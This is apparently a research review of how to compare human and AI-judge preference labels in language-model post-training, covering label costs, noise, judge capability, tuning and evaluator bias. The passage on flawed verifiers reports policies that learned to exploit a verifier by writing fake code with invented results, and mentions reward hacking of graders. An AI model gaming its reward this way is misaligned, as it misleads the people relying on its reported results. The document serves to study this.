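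The synthetic price depends more on the team's choices. Judging accounts for $1,053 of the $1,068 spent on helpfulness data, because the judge voted 32 times on every pair. On average, 92% of those votes agreed with the majority, so a single vote would usually have given the same label. A single vote would have cut the price to roughly $0.0005 per example, so $1,000 would buy about two million examples.

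The study's weakest human data was SHP, which comes from Reddit. Policies trained on it ended up below the untrained baseline for all three models. The team restricted the data to four question-and-answer forums, took one pair per post and required a clear difference in score, but the gap remained. They concluded that the preference signal itself was probably at fault. That is plausible, since Reddit scores depend on humor and early visibility as well as helpfulness. But SFT also taught these policies to write like forum commenters, which could lower their win rate even with perfect labels. Having a judge relabel the same SHP pairs would help separate the two explanations.

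### Equal information

Comparing labels by information requires a way to convert error rates into numbers of labels. Suppose a labeler gives the wrong label with probability $e$, independently on every pair, and a candidate reward model disagrees with the correct labels on a fraction $R$ of pairs. It disagrees with the labels it actually sees when it is wrong and the label is right, or the other way round:

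$$\tilde{R} = (1-e)R + e(1-R) = e + (1-2e)R.$$

Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, proves this relation, which goes back to Angluin and Laird in 1988, and works out what it means for sample sizes. The better of two candidates still looks better on average, but the visible gap between them shrinks by a factor of $1-2e$. Sampling noise shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels. Detecting the smaller gap therefore takes $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels, and $n$ noisy labels are worth about

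$$n_{\text{eff}} = n\,(1-2e)^2$$

error-free ones.

A label that is correct 80% of the time is worth $0.6^2 = 0.36$ of a perfect label, and one that is correct 75% of the time is worth $0.5^2 = 0.25$. The ratio of the two is 1.44, which gives the 14,400 judge labels. A label's worth falls quickly as accuracy approaches chance, to only 0.04 at 60% accuracy.

The same factor appears in theory about preference training. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, studied a version of DPO whose loss corrects for a known rate of random flips. For a simplified class of policies with $d$ parameters, they bounded the error by a quantity of order

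$$\frac{1}{1-2e}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

As $e$ rises, $n$ must again grow as $1/(1-2e)^2$ to keep this bound constant. The guarantee doesn't cover standard DPO, which lacks the correction, and its performance fell in the paper's experiments when many labels were wrong.

If all labeling errors were random, there would be little reason to run comparisons at equal dollars. At $1.30 per human label and $0.0102 per AI label, a judge that was right on only 54.4% of pairs would provide as much information per dollar as people who never made a mistake. But in the helpfulness experiments, 10,000 human examples beat any number of synthetic ones for two of the three models, so something other than random label noise must have limited the synthetic data.

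The formula is also only approximate when errors cluster on hard pairs. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reports an experiment with 300,000 simulated labels, of which Bradley-Terry noise flipped 33.6%. The formula would count them as equivalent to about 32,000 clean labels. The real loss was probably smaller, because Bradley-Terry flips fall mostly on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a wrong label does less damage. Results with noisy labels followed the same scaling trend as those with clean labels, though less tightly, and the paper suggests that more noisy labels are needed for the trend to become clear.

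Equally accurate labels can provide different amounts of information, depending on which pairs are labeled. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) compared ways of choosing pairs to label in simulations with a fixed number of labels. The gap to the optimal policy was 58–61% smaller with its own method than with one existing method, and 4–44% smaller than with another. An arm that uses its labels on more informative pairs can therefore beat an arm with the same number of equally accurate labels. Labeling the same pairs in both arms removes this difference.

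### When errors are systematic

The formula assumes that an error on one pair is unrelated to errors on others. If a judge always picks the longer response, its mistakes all favor length, and the policy learns that length is good. Extra labels reinforce this bias, and extra votes from the same judge don't remove it. A panel of judges helps less than its size suggests, because correlated errors can leave it with a small effective vote count (*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, 2026).

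Lambert describes human preference data as high-noise and low-bias, and synthetic preference data as the reverse. A simple model shows what this implies for budgets. Let a policy fall short of the best possible score by

$$b + \frac{k}{n_{\text{eff}}}$$

points, where $b$ is the lasting damage from systematic errors and $k$ determines how much the random errors matter. Set $k$ to 3,200. People err at random on 30% of pairs and have no systematic bias. The judge errs at random on only 10%, but its biases cost two points however many labels it supplies.

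If human labels cost $1 and judge labels $0.01, the better source depends on what the experimenter equalizes:

| What the arms share | Human labels | Judge labels | Human shortfall | Judge shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of labels | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20.0 | 7.0 |
| Information (random errors only) | 4,000 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| A budget of $1,000 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 20.0 | 2.1 |
| A budget of $20,000 | 20,000 | 2,000,000 | 1.0 | 2.0 |

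The AI judge does better than human labelers when both provide the same number of labels, but worse when both provide the same amount of information. When spending is equal, the better source changes once the budget passes about $10,000. The helpfulness curves for Llama and Qwen have much the same shape. Helpfulness rises early and then flattens with synthetic data, but rises late with human data. Judge bias may not be the cause of the flattening, because the limits of the 8B model that wrote the responses could also explain it.

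Systematic errors can do more damage when a judge or verifier scores new outputs during training, because the policy can learn to exploit them. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained two models on decimal arithmetic with an accurate verifier to which they had added known errors. Randomly accepting 20% of wrong answers, or rejecting 50% of right ones, slowed training but barely changed the final accuracy. When the verifier accepted any response containing "Certainly", accuracy stopped improving too early. When it accepted any response containing "python", accuracy fell to nearly zero, because the policy learned to write what looked like code followed by an invented result.

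The initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes. One verifier accepted wrong answers slightly above or below the correct value. When Egashira and colleagues removed one side of that range, the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, but the final policies were worse, apparently because training now pushed them consistently toward overestimates or underestimates. Systematically rejecting correct answers did much less harm. Another verifier rejected every answer in English, and the policies still improved once they had learned to get around the rule.

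*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such experiments, similarly attributes the harm less to the error rate than to whether the policy can find and reproduce the error. It adds that random errors also lower the final result when the training budget is fixed and a penalty limits drift. The delay they cause is harmless only if training is extended to make up for it. An experimenter can compare two sources by accuracy alone only if they know that both sources' errors are mostly random, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

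### Hidden budgets

The price of a label excludes much of what an arm uses. A judge arm may depend on human labels that don't appear in its training data. For example, researchers may choose the judge's prompt by trying several and keeping the one that agrees best with people, as Lee and colleagues did. At $1.30 each, 1,000 human labels for this purpose would cost $1,300, more than the largest synthetic budget in the dollar-matched study.

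This problem arose earlier in weakly supervised classification, where models learn from cheap, unreliable labels. *Weaker Than You Think* (2023) found that such methods relied on clean validation labels for decisions like when to stop training. Without any clean labels, the methods did no better than the weak labels. Training directly on the clean labels beat nearly all of these methods, and on most datasets this took little more than ten examples per class. *Stronger Than You Think* (2025) therefore treats weak supervision as useful only if it beats a model trained on the validation labels alone.

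A study of AI judges can include the same control, an arm trained only on the human labels used to set up the judge. This arm may perform relatively poorly in preference training, since a few hundred human examples did little for most of the models in the dollar-matched study. But it costs little to run, and without it nobody can tell how much of the judge arm's success could have come from training directly on those labels.

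Someone also has to write a verifier's reference answers or test suites. A researcher can download them for free with a public mathematics dataset, but a developer entering a new domain has to pay for them. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI has bought hundreds of simulated websites for training agents, and that such websites often cost about $20,000 each. The same money would buy about 15,000 human-labeled examples at $1.30 each. Builders of training environments told the research group Epoch AI that making graders robust to reward hacking takes many rounds of revision.

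These are largely one-time costs. A $20,000 environment costs $20,000 per run if a developer uses it once and $1,000 per run if the developer uses it twenty times. A comparison that reports setup costs separately from the cost of each run lets readers calculate the cost per run for their own case. Reducing setup work can also make training slower. *On the Generalization Gap in LLM Planning* (2026) compared training on reference plans, which a planning program must compute in advance, with training using a verifier that only checks the policy's own plans. The verifier removed the need to compute a reference plan for every training example, but each pass through the data took longer, and the total time to reach the best performance was no lower.

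Live scoring adds a cost for every output. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) priced AI judges that grade answers to medical questions against written criteria. Grading 1,000 responses cost $0.08 with the cheapest judge and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, which they used only to evaluate finished policies. For 96,000 responses, the run size they use to illustrate computing costs, that is about $8 against $12,800. Arms with the same number of scored outputs can therefore differ in grading cost by a factor of more than a thousand.

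More expensive judges didn't reliably produce better policies. An 8B model scored 0.45 after training with Gemma 4 26B as judge, which cost $0.45 per 1,000 responses, and 0.46 with the much more expensive Grok 4.20. Plesner and colleagues didn't repeat their runs with controlled seeds, so the 0.01 gap may well be due to chance.

Measured in computing time, the cost of scoring ranges from negligible to dominant:

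- In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (2026), a simple text-overlap reward lengthened each training step by 0.7% compared with a random reward, and a reward model lengthened it by 8.3%.
- *DecomposeRL* (2026) reports 240 GPU-hours for a run with a 32B judge and 48 with a set of small ones, plus 24 hours to train the small judges once. Average accuracy fell from 86.3 to 85.8.
- *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared a large judge that took 24.98 hours of judging with a small one that took 2.33, and the small one produced the better policy. GPT-4o had labeled the small judge's training data and also scored the finished policies, which may have helped it.
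- Programs can cost more than judges. In *JURY-RL* (2026), a verifier that requires formal proofs brought early training steps to about 300 seconds, against 180 with an AI judge.

If the total computing budget is fixed, more time spent on scoring leaves less for training. Matching arms by training steps doesn't account for scoring time, while matching them by GPU-hours means the arm with the slower scorer trains for fewer steps.

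Hyperparameter tuning is the easiest of these costs to overlook. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B model with different learning rates and values of the drift coefficient $\beta$. The best and worst settings differed by about 295 Elo points, so the best policy would beat the worst about 84% of the time. DPO's total improvement over the SFT model was 176 points, and the worst settings made the policy worse than the SFT model. A researcher who tunes one arm and not the other can easily create a difference larger than any plausible effect of the reward source.

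Using identical settings in both arms doesn't solve the problem. Mahadik and colleagues repeated their experiments on a second preference dataset and found that good settings for one didn't reliably carry over to the other. They replaced the whole dataset, so it's unclear how much the best settings shift when only the labels change. In the dollar-matched study, the arms shared settings but differed greatly in size. With two passes over the data and 16 pairs per update, the $100 human arm got about 10 DPO updates, while the $1,000 synthetic helpfulness arm got over 12,000. One learning rate is unlikely to suit both. Plesner and colleagues list as a limitation that they didn't tune separately for their weaker judges.

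The straightforward control is to give every arm the same number of tuning trials. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) instead compared untuned reinforcement learning with a baseline, fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, that received 27 tuning runs. Poor tuning of the baseline therefore couldn't explain a win for reinforcement learning. This saves computing time, but it only works if the untuned method wins, because a loss might be due to the missing tuning.

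Tuning also requires a score for comparing settings, and producing that score can take more labels. Mahadik and colleagues found validation loss a poor guide because the settings that minimized it performed, on average, about halfway between the best and the worst. They recommend evaluating the policies directly, and found that short runs covering 20–30% of training already gave a useful ranking. If people do the evaluating, their labels should count toward that arm's budget too.

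## Judges more capable than the human labelers

Two arms of an experiment can have the same prompts, responses, number of labels and tuning, but one labeler may still be better informed than the other. Suppose a prompt asks about combining two medicines, and the friendlier of two answers recommends a dangerous mixture. A crowdworker without medical training may well pick that answer. An AI judge that can recognize the danger picks the other one, and over thousands of such pairs the policy learns some of the pharmacology. Lee and colleagues point out that training a reward model on AI labels amounts to "a form of model distillation", in which one model learns to reproduce the behavior of another. If the policy trained on the judge's labels then wins, the experiment may show only that an informed labeler beats an uninformed one, and a pharmacist's labels might have worked just as well.

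The two explanations can be separated on paper. Write $Q(s,a)$ for the quality of a policy trained by source $s$ with ability $a$ at the labeling task, with everything else equal. Then

$$\underbrace{Q(J,a_J)-Q(H,a_H)}_{\text{measured difference}} = \underbrace{Q(J,a_J)-Q(J,a_H)}_{\text{capability gap}} + \underbrace{Q(J,a_H)-Q(H,a_H)}_{\text{source effect}}.$$

Estimating $Q(J,a_H)$ requires a judge that is no better at the task than the human labelers. Suppose crowdworkers' labels produce a win rate of 55%, a strong judge's labels 62%, and labels from a small judge that makes as many mistakes as the crowdworkers 54%. The strong judge's 7-point lead over the crowdworkers is the sum of a capability effect of 8 points (62 − 54) and a source effect of −1 point (54 − 55). Without the small judge, a study can measure only the 7-point total.

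Reusing old datasets tends to widen the gap between judges and human labelers. Lee and colleagues compared PaLM 2 Large, a 2023 model, with human labels that OpenAI released in 2020 and Anthropic in 2022. Banerjee and colleagues used the same two datasets in November 2026, with a judge from 2025. Because the human labels stay fixed while judges improve, each repetition of the experiment will tend to favor AI feedback more, even if people have become no worse at labeling.

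### Teacher, critic and evaluator

The best-known study of the capability gap, by Sharma and colleagues (2024), had no human arm. They asked why training on AI feedback improved open models so much. They used strong language models in three roles: a teacher writes responses for the policy to imitate, a critic picks the better of two responses during training, and an evaluator compares the finished policies. Popular recipes at the time used GPT-3.5 as the teacher and the much stronger GPT-4 as the critic.

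The researchers took about 46,000 single-turn prompts from ShareGPT. They used 10% for SFT on the teacher's responses, because SFT on more prompts barely improved Llama 7B, and kept the other 90% for AI feedback. For each of the remaining prompts, GPT-4 or Claude acted as the critic and chose between a response from the teacher and one from the policy. DPO then trained the policy on these choices. The critic also evaluated each policy by comparing its responses with those of an older OpenAI model on 805 instructions.

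With GPT-3.5 as teacher, AI feedback raised win rates by more than 10 points over SFT alone, except for Llama 7B with GPT-4's feedback. The team then dropped the feedback, had the critic write responses to all the prompts, and trained each base model to imitate them. These models matched or beat the ones trained with AI feedback. When the critic also replaced GPT-3.5 as the teacher for the initial 10%, the feedback stage added little or nothing. Most of the apparent benefit of feedback therefore came from access to GPT-4 or Claude, and imitation alone provided that benefit at least as well.

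Llama 7B's small gain could have come from uninformative response pairs or from the model itself. To find out, the team trained Llama 7B and Mistral 7B on each other's preference data:

| Policy | Win rate with Llama 7B's pairs | Win rate with Mistral 7B's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 68.5 | 71.1 |

Mistral's pairs added 2.6 points for either model, which is about one standard error of the difference. Changing the base model made a difference of 23.5 points, so the critic's labels had much less influence than the base model.

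Sharma and colleagues also built a toy model of how imitation can beat feedback. It is a bandit problem, meaning a single choice among options with fixed rewards, here 100 of them. The teacher's choices center on the 80th percentile of reward and the student's on the 40th. One policy imitates 500,000 of the teacher's choices. The other learns a reward function $r$ from 500,000 pairs of the student's own choices, labeled using the true reward, and then picks option $a$ with probability

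$$\pi(a) \propto \pi_s(a)\,\exp\!\big(r(a)/\beta\big),$$

where $\pi_s$ is the student's original distribution and $\beta$ is 0.1. Feedback improved the student but left it well short of imitation. The student rarely tried the best options, so the pairs contained few of them, and even a labeler with access to the true reward cannot reinforce a response that nobody wrote.

In the bandit, both responses in each pair come from the student, but in the experiments it is meant to explain, the teacher wrote one of them. When GPT-4 was the teacher, DPO added little even though the preference data contained many good responses. A likelier reason is that GPT-4 nearly always preferred its own response to a small policy's, so the labels duplicated what the policy had already learned by imitation.

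Sharma and colleagues searched over learning rates for SFT but used one learning rate and one value of $\beta$ for all DPO runs, which may have lowered the feedback arm's performance. Using the critic as the evaluator adds a separate bias. The study has no human arm, so it can't be used to estimate how much of any difference between human and AI feedback comes from ability.

The paper warns against extending its result to human feedback. Collecting human preferences makes sense because people find it slow and tiring to write excellent responses but can recognize one fairly easily. For a language model, comparing responses may cost more than writing one, since a comparison prompt has to include both responses and is usually longer than a prompt and its answer. An experiment that uses GPT-4 only to label responses may therefore leave out the better and cheaper option of having it write them.

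### Gains without a strong judge

Later work shows that preference training can help even when no strong model writes or labels the data. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) started from the 8B SFT model of the Tulu 3 recipe. In the original recipe, strong models write the responses and GPT-4o scores them, at a cost of about $10,000. Geng and colleagues instead paired responses from a 3B model and a 1.5B model of the same family, and always labeled the 3B model's response as preferred, without using a judge. Training on these pairs raised the policy's average over 11 benchmarks from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original data.

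They also had GPT-4o, a frontier judge, relabel the same pairs. It agreed with the rule on 80.5% of them, and the resulting policy averaged 62.9. That is within half a point of the policy trained on the rule's labels, even though the rule never reads the responses. GPT-4o and a group of crowdworkers would probably also look equal on pairs like these, whatever their abilities. An experiment can detect a capability gap only if it includes pairs that weak labelers get wrong.

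These results limit how far the 2024 finding generalizes. Geng and colleagues found that DPO on the 3B model's responses improved the policy more than imitating a 72B model's responses did. They acknowledge that their starting model had already imitated strong responses, which may have left little for further imitation to add. But Sharma and colleagues' last test also began with imitation of a strong model, and DPO then added almost nothing. The two studies used different starting models, preference pairs and benchmarks, any of which could explain the different results.

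Geng and colleagues also ran a small experiment on a 3B model that used an average of 5.9 bold headings per response. Training it to imitate responses with three headings lowered the average to 4.4, while DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1. Preference training taught the model to move in one direction, toward more headings, and it went far beyond anything in the data. The bandit leaves out this effect because its student has 100 separate options and no such direction to follow. A policy can therefore end up better than the responses it trained on, but not every pairing works. Preferring a 72B model's responses to those of a 32B or 14B model made the policy worse.

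Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, varied the labeler directly and included human labels. They trained OPT models on response pairs from HH-RLHF, using either the original crowdworker labels or labels from a model with only 125 million parameters. A large reward model scored the policies trained on the small model's labels about the same as those trained on human labels, or higher. Tao and Li then trained a 1.3B policy with labels from models of 125 million, 1.3 billion and 8 billion parameters, and from GPT-4. The three smaller labelers gave similar results, and the smallest sometimes did better than GPT-4.

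The labelers differed in preparation as well as size, which weakens this apparent evidence against a capability gap. Tao and Li had trained the three smaller models on human labels from another part of HH-RLHF, while GPT-4 only received a prompt. The 125-million-parameter model's labels in effect reflected what it had learned from thousands of crowdworkers' choices, so its arm indirectly measures human feedback.

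The test was also not very sensitive to the labels. The tiny labeler agreed with the crowdworkers on 60.6% of pairs. Training on all its labels raised the reward score by 2.61 over the untuned model, and training only on the pairs where it contradicted the crowdworkers still raised the score by 1.79. Tao and Li take this partly as a sign of errors in the human labels, since the reward model agreed with the tiny labeler on 44.3% of the pairs where it and the crowdworkers disagreed. That is plausible, but each policy also began by imitating the responses its labeler preferred, and imitating almost any assistant's responses would improve an untuned model. Training on labels that all contradicted the crowdworkers reduced the gain by less than a third, so a tie between two labelers in this test is weak evidence about the quality of either one's labels.

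A judge's strength can matter a great deal when it has to choose between responses to the same prompt. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) tests how well cheap judges pick the best of several responses, with GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. GPT-5-mini obtained 52% of the available improvement and GPT-4.1-nano obtained 2%. Their overall correlations with the reference were 0.84 and 0.49, but much of that agreement came from telling easy prompts from hard ones, which made the smaller judge look more useful than it was. Within a single prompt, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.29. This test did not train a policy, but preference labels require the same kind of choice.

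### Which people?

"Human labels" can come from anonymous crowdworkers, annotators who follow detailed guidelines, experts, or experts with two minutes per item. Labels from these groups can differ from one another as much as human labels differ from an AI judge's.

The rate at which two labelers agree gives a rough idea of what their labels are worth. If both err at random on a fraction $e$ of pairs, independently of each other, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

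$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad 2A-1 = (1-2e)^2.$$

The right-hand side is the factor that converted noisy labels into error-free ones in the discussion of budgets. An agreement rate of 80% implies that each label is worth 0.6 of a perfect one, and a rate of 60% implies only 0.2. The two authors who checked Banerjee and colleagues' evaluator agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness items but only 60% of the summaries, so by this estimate their labels were worth three times as much for helpfulness as for summaries. The estimate is rough, with 50 items per task, and it assumes that each pair has a right answer. Crowdworkers on Anthropic's helpfulness data agreed 63% of the time, which implies a value of 0.26.

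The instructions given to labelers may also matter. The annotators for HelpSteer3, the best human helpfulness data in that study, followed explicit guidelines. But HelpSteer3's prompts and responses also differ from those of the other datasets, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the labelers.

Experts are the natural comparison for a strong judge, provided they have enough time to use their expertise. If a mathematician needs ten minutes to find the error in a proof but is given only two, they have to go by the proof's appearance, as a crowdworker would. The same person's labels might be nearly perfect without the limit. If a judge beats the mathematician under the two-minute limit, part of its lead comes from the limit, and readers can't tell this from a study that describes its labelers only as "experts".

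People may also disagree with themselves. In *Position*, a paper on whether annotations reflect real preferences, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for annotators who had rated the same or very similar content more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations, one annotator scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rate how harmful prompts are, one gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. When a PluriHarms annotator rated two prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 30 points 16.7% of the time.

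This inconsistency skews the labels toward lower harm. The less consistent half of the PluriHarms annotators rated prompts 13.2 points less harmful, on average, than the more consistent half. Filtering out the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Demographic, ideological and psychological measures predicted almost none of the inconsistency, so researchers can't screen for it with a questionnaire and have to repeat some items to detect it.

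The filtered labels aren't necessarily better. An annotator who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the filter may partly select for severe raters. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model. For a comparison of reward sources, the 18.6% measures how much the human arm depends on which annotators it includes. Two research teams could recruit from the same pool, apply different quality rules, and get opposite majority labels on nearly one prompt in five.

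### One hard label against many votes

A judge's labels often give the training algorithm more information than a person's. Lee and colleagues had their judge compare every pair of responses twice, once in each order, and averaged the probabilities. The resulting label might be 0.6 for one response and 0.4 for the other, whereas their human labels were always 0 or 1.

The loss for a tied pair, which counted half a vote for each response, extends to any label $p$. With $\Delta$ for the difference between the reward model's two scores, it becomes

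$$-\,p\log\sigma(\Delta) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta),$$

which is smallest when $\sigma(\Delta)=p$. A label of 0.6 asks for a score difference of about 0.4 and no more. A label of 1 always asks for a larger difference, even if the person who gave it was nearly undecided. The judge's reward model therefore learns which differences are small, and the human reward model has to infer this from other pairs. Lee and colleagues chose probabilities for the judge precisely because they carry more information than a hard label. Human labels could have carried some of it too. The annotators of the summarization data had rated their confidence, and the team used those ratings to select clear cases when testing judge prompts, but the human arm's labels stayed binary.

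Voting gives the judge another advantage. If a labeler is right 70% of the time and its votes are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time and a majority of five 84%. By the formula for the value of noisy labels, a five-vote label is worth 0.45 of a perfect one, compared with 0.16 for a single vote. On a fixed set of pairs, an arm with five votes per pair thus has nearly three times as much information as an arm with one, even if the labelers are equally good. (If new pairs are cheap, five single votes on five different pairs are worth more still, at 0.8.)

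Extra votes from a single judge add less than this, because its errors repeat. Combining different models can help more. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) reports that averaging three judges built on different models reduced their deviation from human ratings by 35% for toxicity and 37% for sentiment. If the judges' errors were independent and equal in size, the reduction would be about 42%, so their errors on these simple rating tasks seem to have been only modestly correlated. In a comparison of three pooled judges with individual crowdworkers, this gain would count in the judges' favor, although pooling three people could have improved the human labels by a similar amount.

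Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, made label form the center of their method. A judge with at most half a billion parameters, trained on 30% of the human labels, labels the remaining pairs. Each pair then counts in the DPO loss in proportion to the judge's confidence,

$$w = 2\,\big(\sigma(d) - 0.5\big),$$

where $d$ is the difference between the judge's scores for the two responses. A pair that the judge can't separate gets a weight of 0, and one that it is certain about gets a weight of 1. The control arm trains on the same pairs with human labels at full weight.

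Their main result is that weighted judge labels beat human labels. However, one of the three datasets in the main comparison is UltraFeedback, whose "human" labels came from GPT-4. On the other two, HH-RLHF and TL;DR, the DPO scores of their two largest policies averaged 64.2 with human labels, 64.1 with unweighted labels from a tiny judge, and 66.1 with weighted ones, so the judge labels led only when weighted.

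Even that lead could come from either the weighting or the new judge, because the unweighted labels came from a different judge, trained by Tao and Li's method. That judge agreed with people only 52% of the time on HH-RLHF, compared with about 63% for the new one. When the new judge was kept and $w$ was replaced with $\sigma(d)$, which gives a pair the judge cannot decide between half the weight of one it is certain about, the average score on HH-RLHF and its two subsets fell from 72.7 to 69.4. This 3.3-point drop from changing the weighting alone is larger than the difference between human and judge labels, although every figure comes from a single run.

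The score is the share of prompts on which a reward model prefers the trained policy's response to the SFT model's. Each arm's SFT model had imitated the responses that its own labeler preferred, so an arm with a worse labeler may have started with a weaker SFT model and had more room to improve. That may be why labels that agreed with people barely more often than chance appeared as good as human labels.

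A simple additional arm, using human labels on the same pairs with the judge's weights, would show how much the weights contributed. If the policy trained this way improved as much as the judge's, the improvement would be due to the weighting.

### Matching the labelers

An experimenter who wants to remove the capability gap first has to measure it. Both the crowdworkers and the judge should be tested on pairs with trustworthy answers, such as responses with planted errors or pairs that experts have checked without a time limit. The judge's agreement with crowdworkers is a poor measure of its accuracy. If crowdworkers are right on 75% of pairs, a perfect judge agrees with them 75% of the time, while a judge that has learned their habits, including their mistakes, might agree 85% of the time and be a worse labeler.

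With that measure, the experimenter can train policies with judges of several sizes and see where the human labelers fall among them. The judge arms can follow *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), which trains judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on labels from one "gold-standard judge" that also evaluates the policies. The judges' ability therefore varies while their training target stays the same. Suppose two such judges are right on 70% and 78% of the checked pairs, and their policies have win rates of 52% and 56%. By interpolation, a judge that matches crowdworkers who are right on 72% should produce a policy with a win rate of about 53%. If the crowdworkers' own policy wins 55% of the time, the source effect is about −2 points for the judge, even if a 14B judge easily beats the crowdworkers.

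A simpler control uses a judge no larger than the policy, to rule out gains that come from knowledge only a bigger model has. Lee and colleagues tried this, and the policy trained on the judge's labels still outperformed the SFT baseline. But size is a poor measure of ability, because a small model may have been trained on a large one's responses, as many now are, and a newer small model may outperform an older large one. This control also doesn't compare the judge with the human labelers, so the judge may still be better or worse at labeling than they are.

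The experimenter can also use more capable human labelers. Expert labels on every pair are expensive, but experts, crowdworkers and the strong judge can all label the same random thousand pairs. Training a small policy on each of the three sets of labels would show whether the judge's lead over crowdworkers holds against subject experts. If the lead disappears, ability explains it. If experts and the judge are equally accurate on the checked pairs but their policies still differ, something else explains the difference, such as a systematic preference for length or politeness.

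Both labelers also need the same information. If the judge's prompt contains a reference answer or a list of criteria, people should see it too, and if people can use a calculator or a search engine, the judge should have it too. Effort is harder to equalize. Banerjee and colleagues' token counts imply that their judge wrote about 12,400 tokens, or word fragments, for each helpfulness pair over its 32 votes. At $15 an hour, the $1.30 they allow for each human-labeled example pays for about five minutes. Tokens can't be converted into minutes, so a practical approach is to run each labeler at two levels of effort, for instance by giving people two or ten minutes per pair and the judge one or 32 votes. If the better source changes between levels, the result depends on how hard each labeler worked.

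Label form is the easiest difference to remove. The experimenter can round the judge's probabilities to 0 or 1 and use one vote per pair, which matches the typical human dataset. Alternatively, the experimenter can have several people label each pair, so that a four-to-one split becomes a label of 0.8, and collect the same number of votes from the judge. Running both versions requires training one extra policy per arm and shows how much of the judge's lead came from the form of its labels.

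## Evaluation by the same kind of judge used in training

Two labelers can be equally good at spotting errors and still differ in taste, meaning the features they reward when neither response is clearly better. One may favor numbered steps and the other plain paragraphs. A policy learns the tastes of the labeler it is trained on, and an evaluator with the same tastes then scores it higher for matching them.

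Suppose a policy trained on human labels and one trained on judge labels are equally accurate. The human-trained policy uses numbered steps in 30% of its answers and the judge-trained policy in 80%. With an AI evaluator, numbered steps raise a response's chance of winning by 20 points, and with people they make no difference. The judge-trained policy then gains 0.5 × 20 = 10 points on its rival under the AI evaluator and nothing under people. It hasn't exploited anything, because numbered steps are a legitimate way to answer and some readers want them. (Policies that learn to fool an evaluator are a separate problem.)

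More generally, let $t_e$ list the credit that evaluator $e$ gives to each feature, and suppose that training on source $s$ shifts a policy's features by $k\,t_s$, in the direction of that source's tastes. If $q$ is a policy's quality apart from taste, the evaluator will measure the judge-trained policy's lead over the human-trained one as

$$(q_J - q_H) + k\;t_e\cdot(t_J - t_H).$$

The second term is the bias. It favors the judge-trained policy if the evaluator's preferences are closer to the judge's than to the human labelers', and the human-trained policy if they are closer to the labelers'. The bias grows with $k$, the distance that training moved the policies.

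An evaluator can share tastes with a reward source in four ways, and each applies to people and verifiers as well as to AI judges:

| What the two share | AI judges | People | Verifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | One model labels the pairs and scores the policies | The same crowdworkers do both jobs | One program supplies the reward and the test score |
| Origin | The evaluator is from the judge's family, or one learned from the other's outputs | New workers pass the same screening | A new program reuses the old one's code |
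| Instructions | Unrelated models get the same prompt or rubric | Different groups follow the same guidelines | Different programs enforce the same rule |
| Kind only | Unrelated models get different prompts | Unrelated groups follow different guidelines | Unrelated programs check only what programs can check |

### Preference leakage

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may prefer its own model's text because that text is better. Separating bias from quality requires at least two judges to score the same responses. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) used such a design to study judges related to the model that produced the training data.

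GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3.3 70B each wrote responses to the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of each student model was fine-tuned on each set. The students were the pretrained versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B, so that earlier instruction tuning couldn't bring in another model's style. Pairs of students then answered the 500 questions of Arena-Hard and the 805 of AlpacaEval 2.0, and the models that had written their training data judged which student did better.

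The leakage score measures how much each student gains from having its own teacher as the judge. Suppose one judge gives its own student a win rate of $m+\delta$, and the rival student's teacher gives that same student $m-\delta$. The score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\delta}{m}+\frac{\delta}{1-m}\right).$$

On AlpacaEval, GPT-4o's Mistral student had a win rate of 55.1% against Gemini's when GPT-4o was the judge and 36.8% when Gemini was the judge, so the winner depended on the judge. The midpoint $m$ of the two win rates is 45.95%, and each is $\delta$ = 9.15 points from it, so the leakage score is ½ × (9.15/45.95 + 9.15/54.05) = 18.4%. When $m$ is near 50%, the score is close to $2\delta$, so a score of 18% means that the two judges' win rates for the same student differ by about 18 points.

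Averaged over the two benchmarks, the scores were:

| Teachers, also serving as judges | Mistral 7B students | Qwen 2.5 14B students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6% | 27.9% |
| LLaMA 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4% | 21.9% |
| GPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 | −0.1% | 1.7% |

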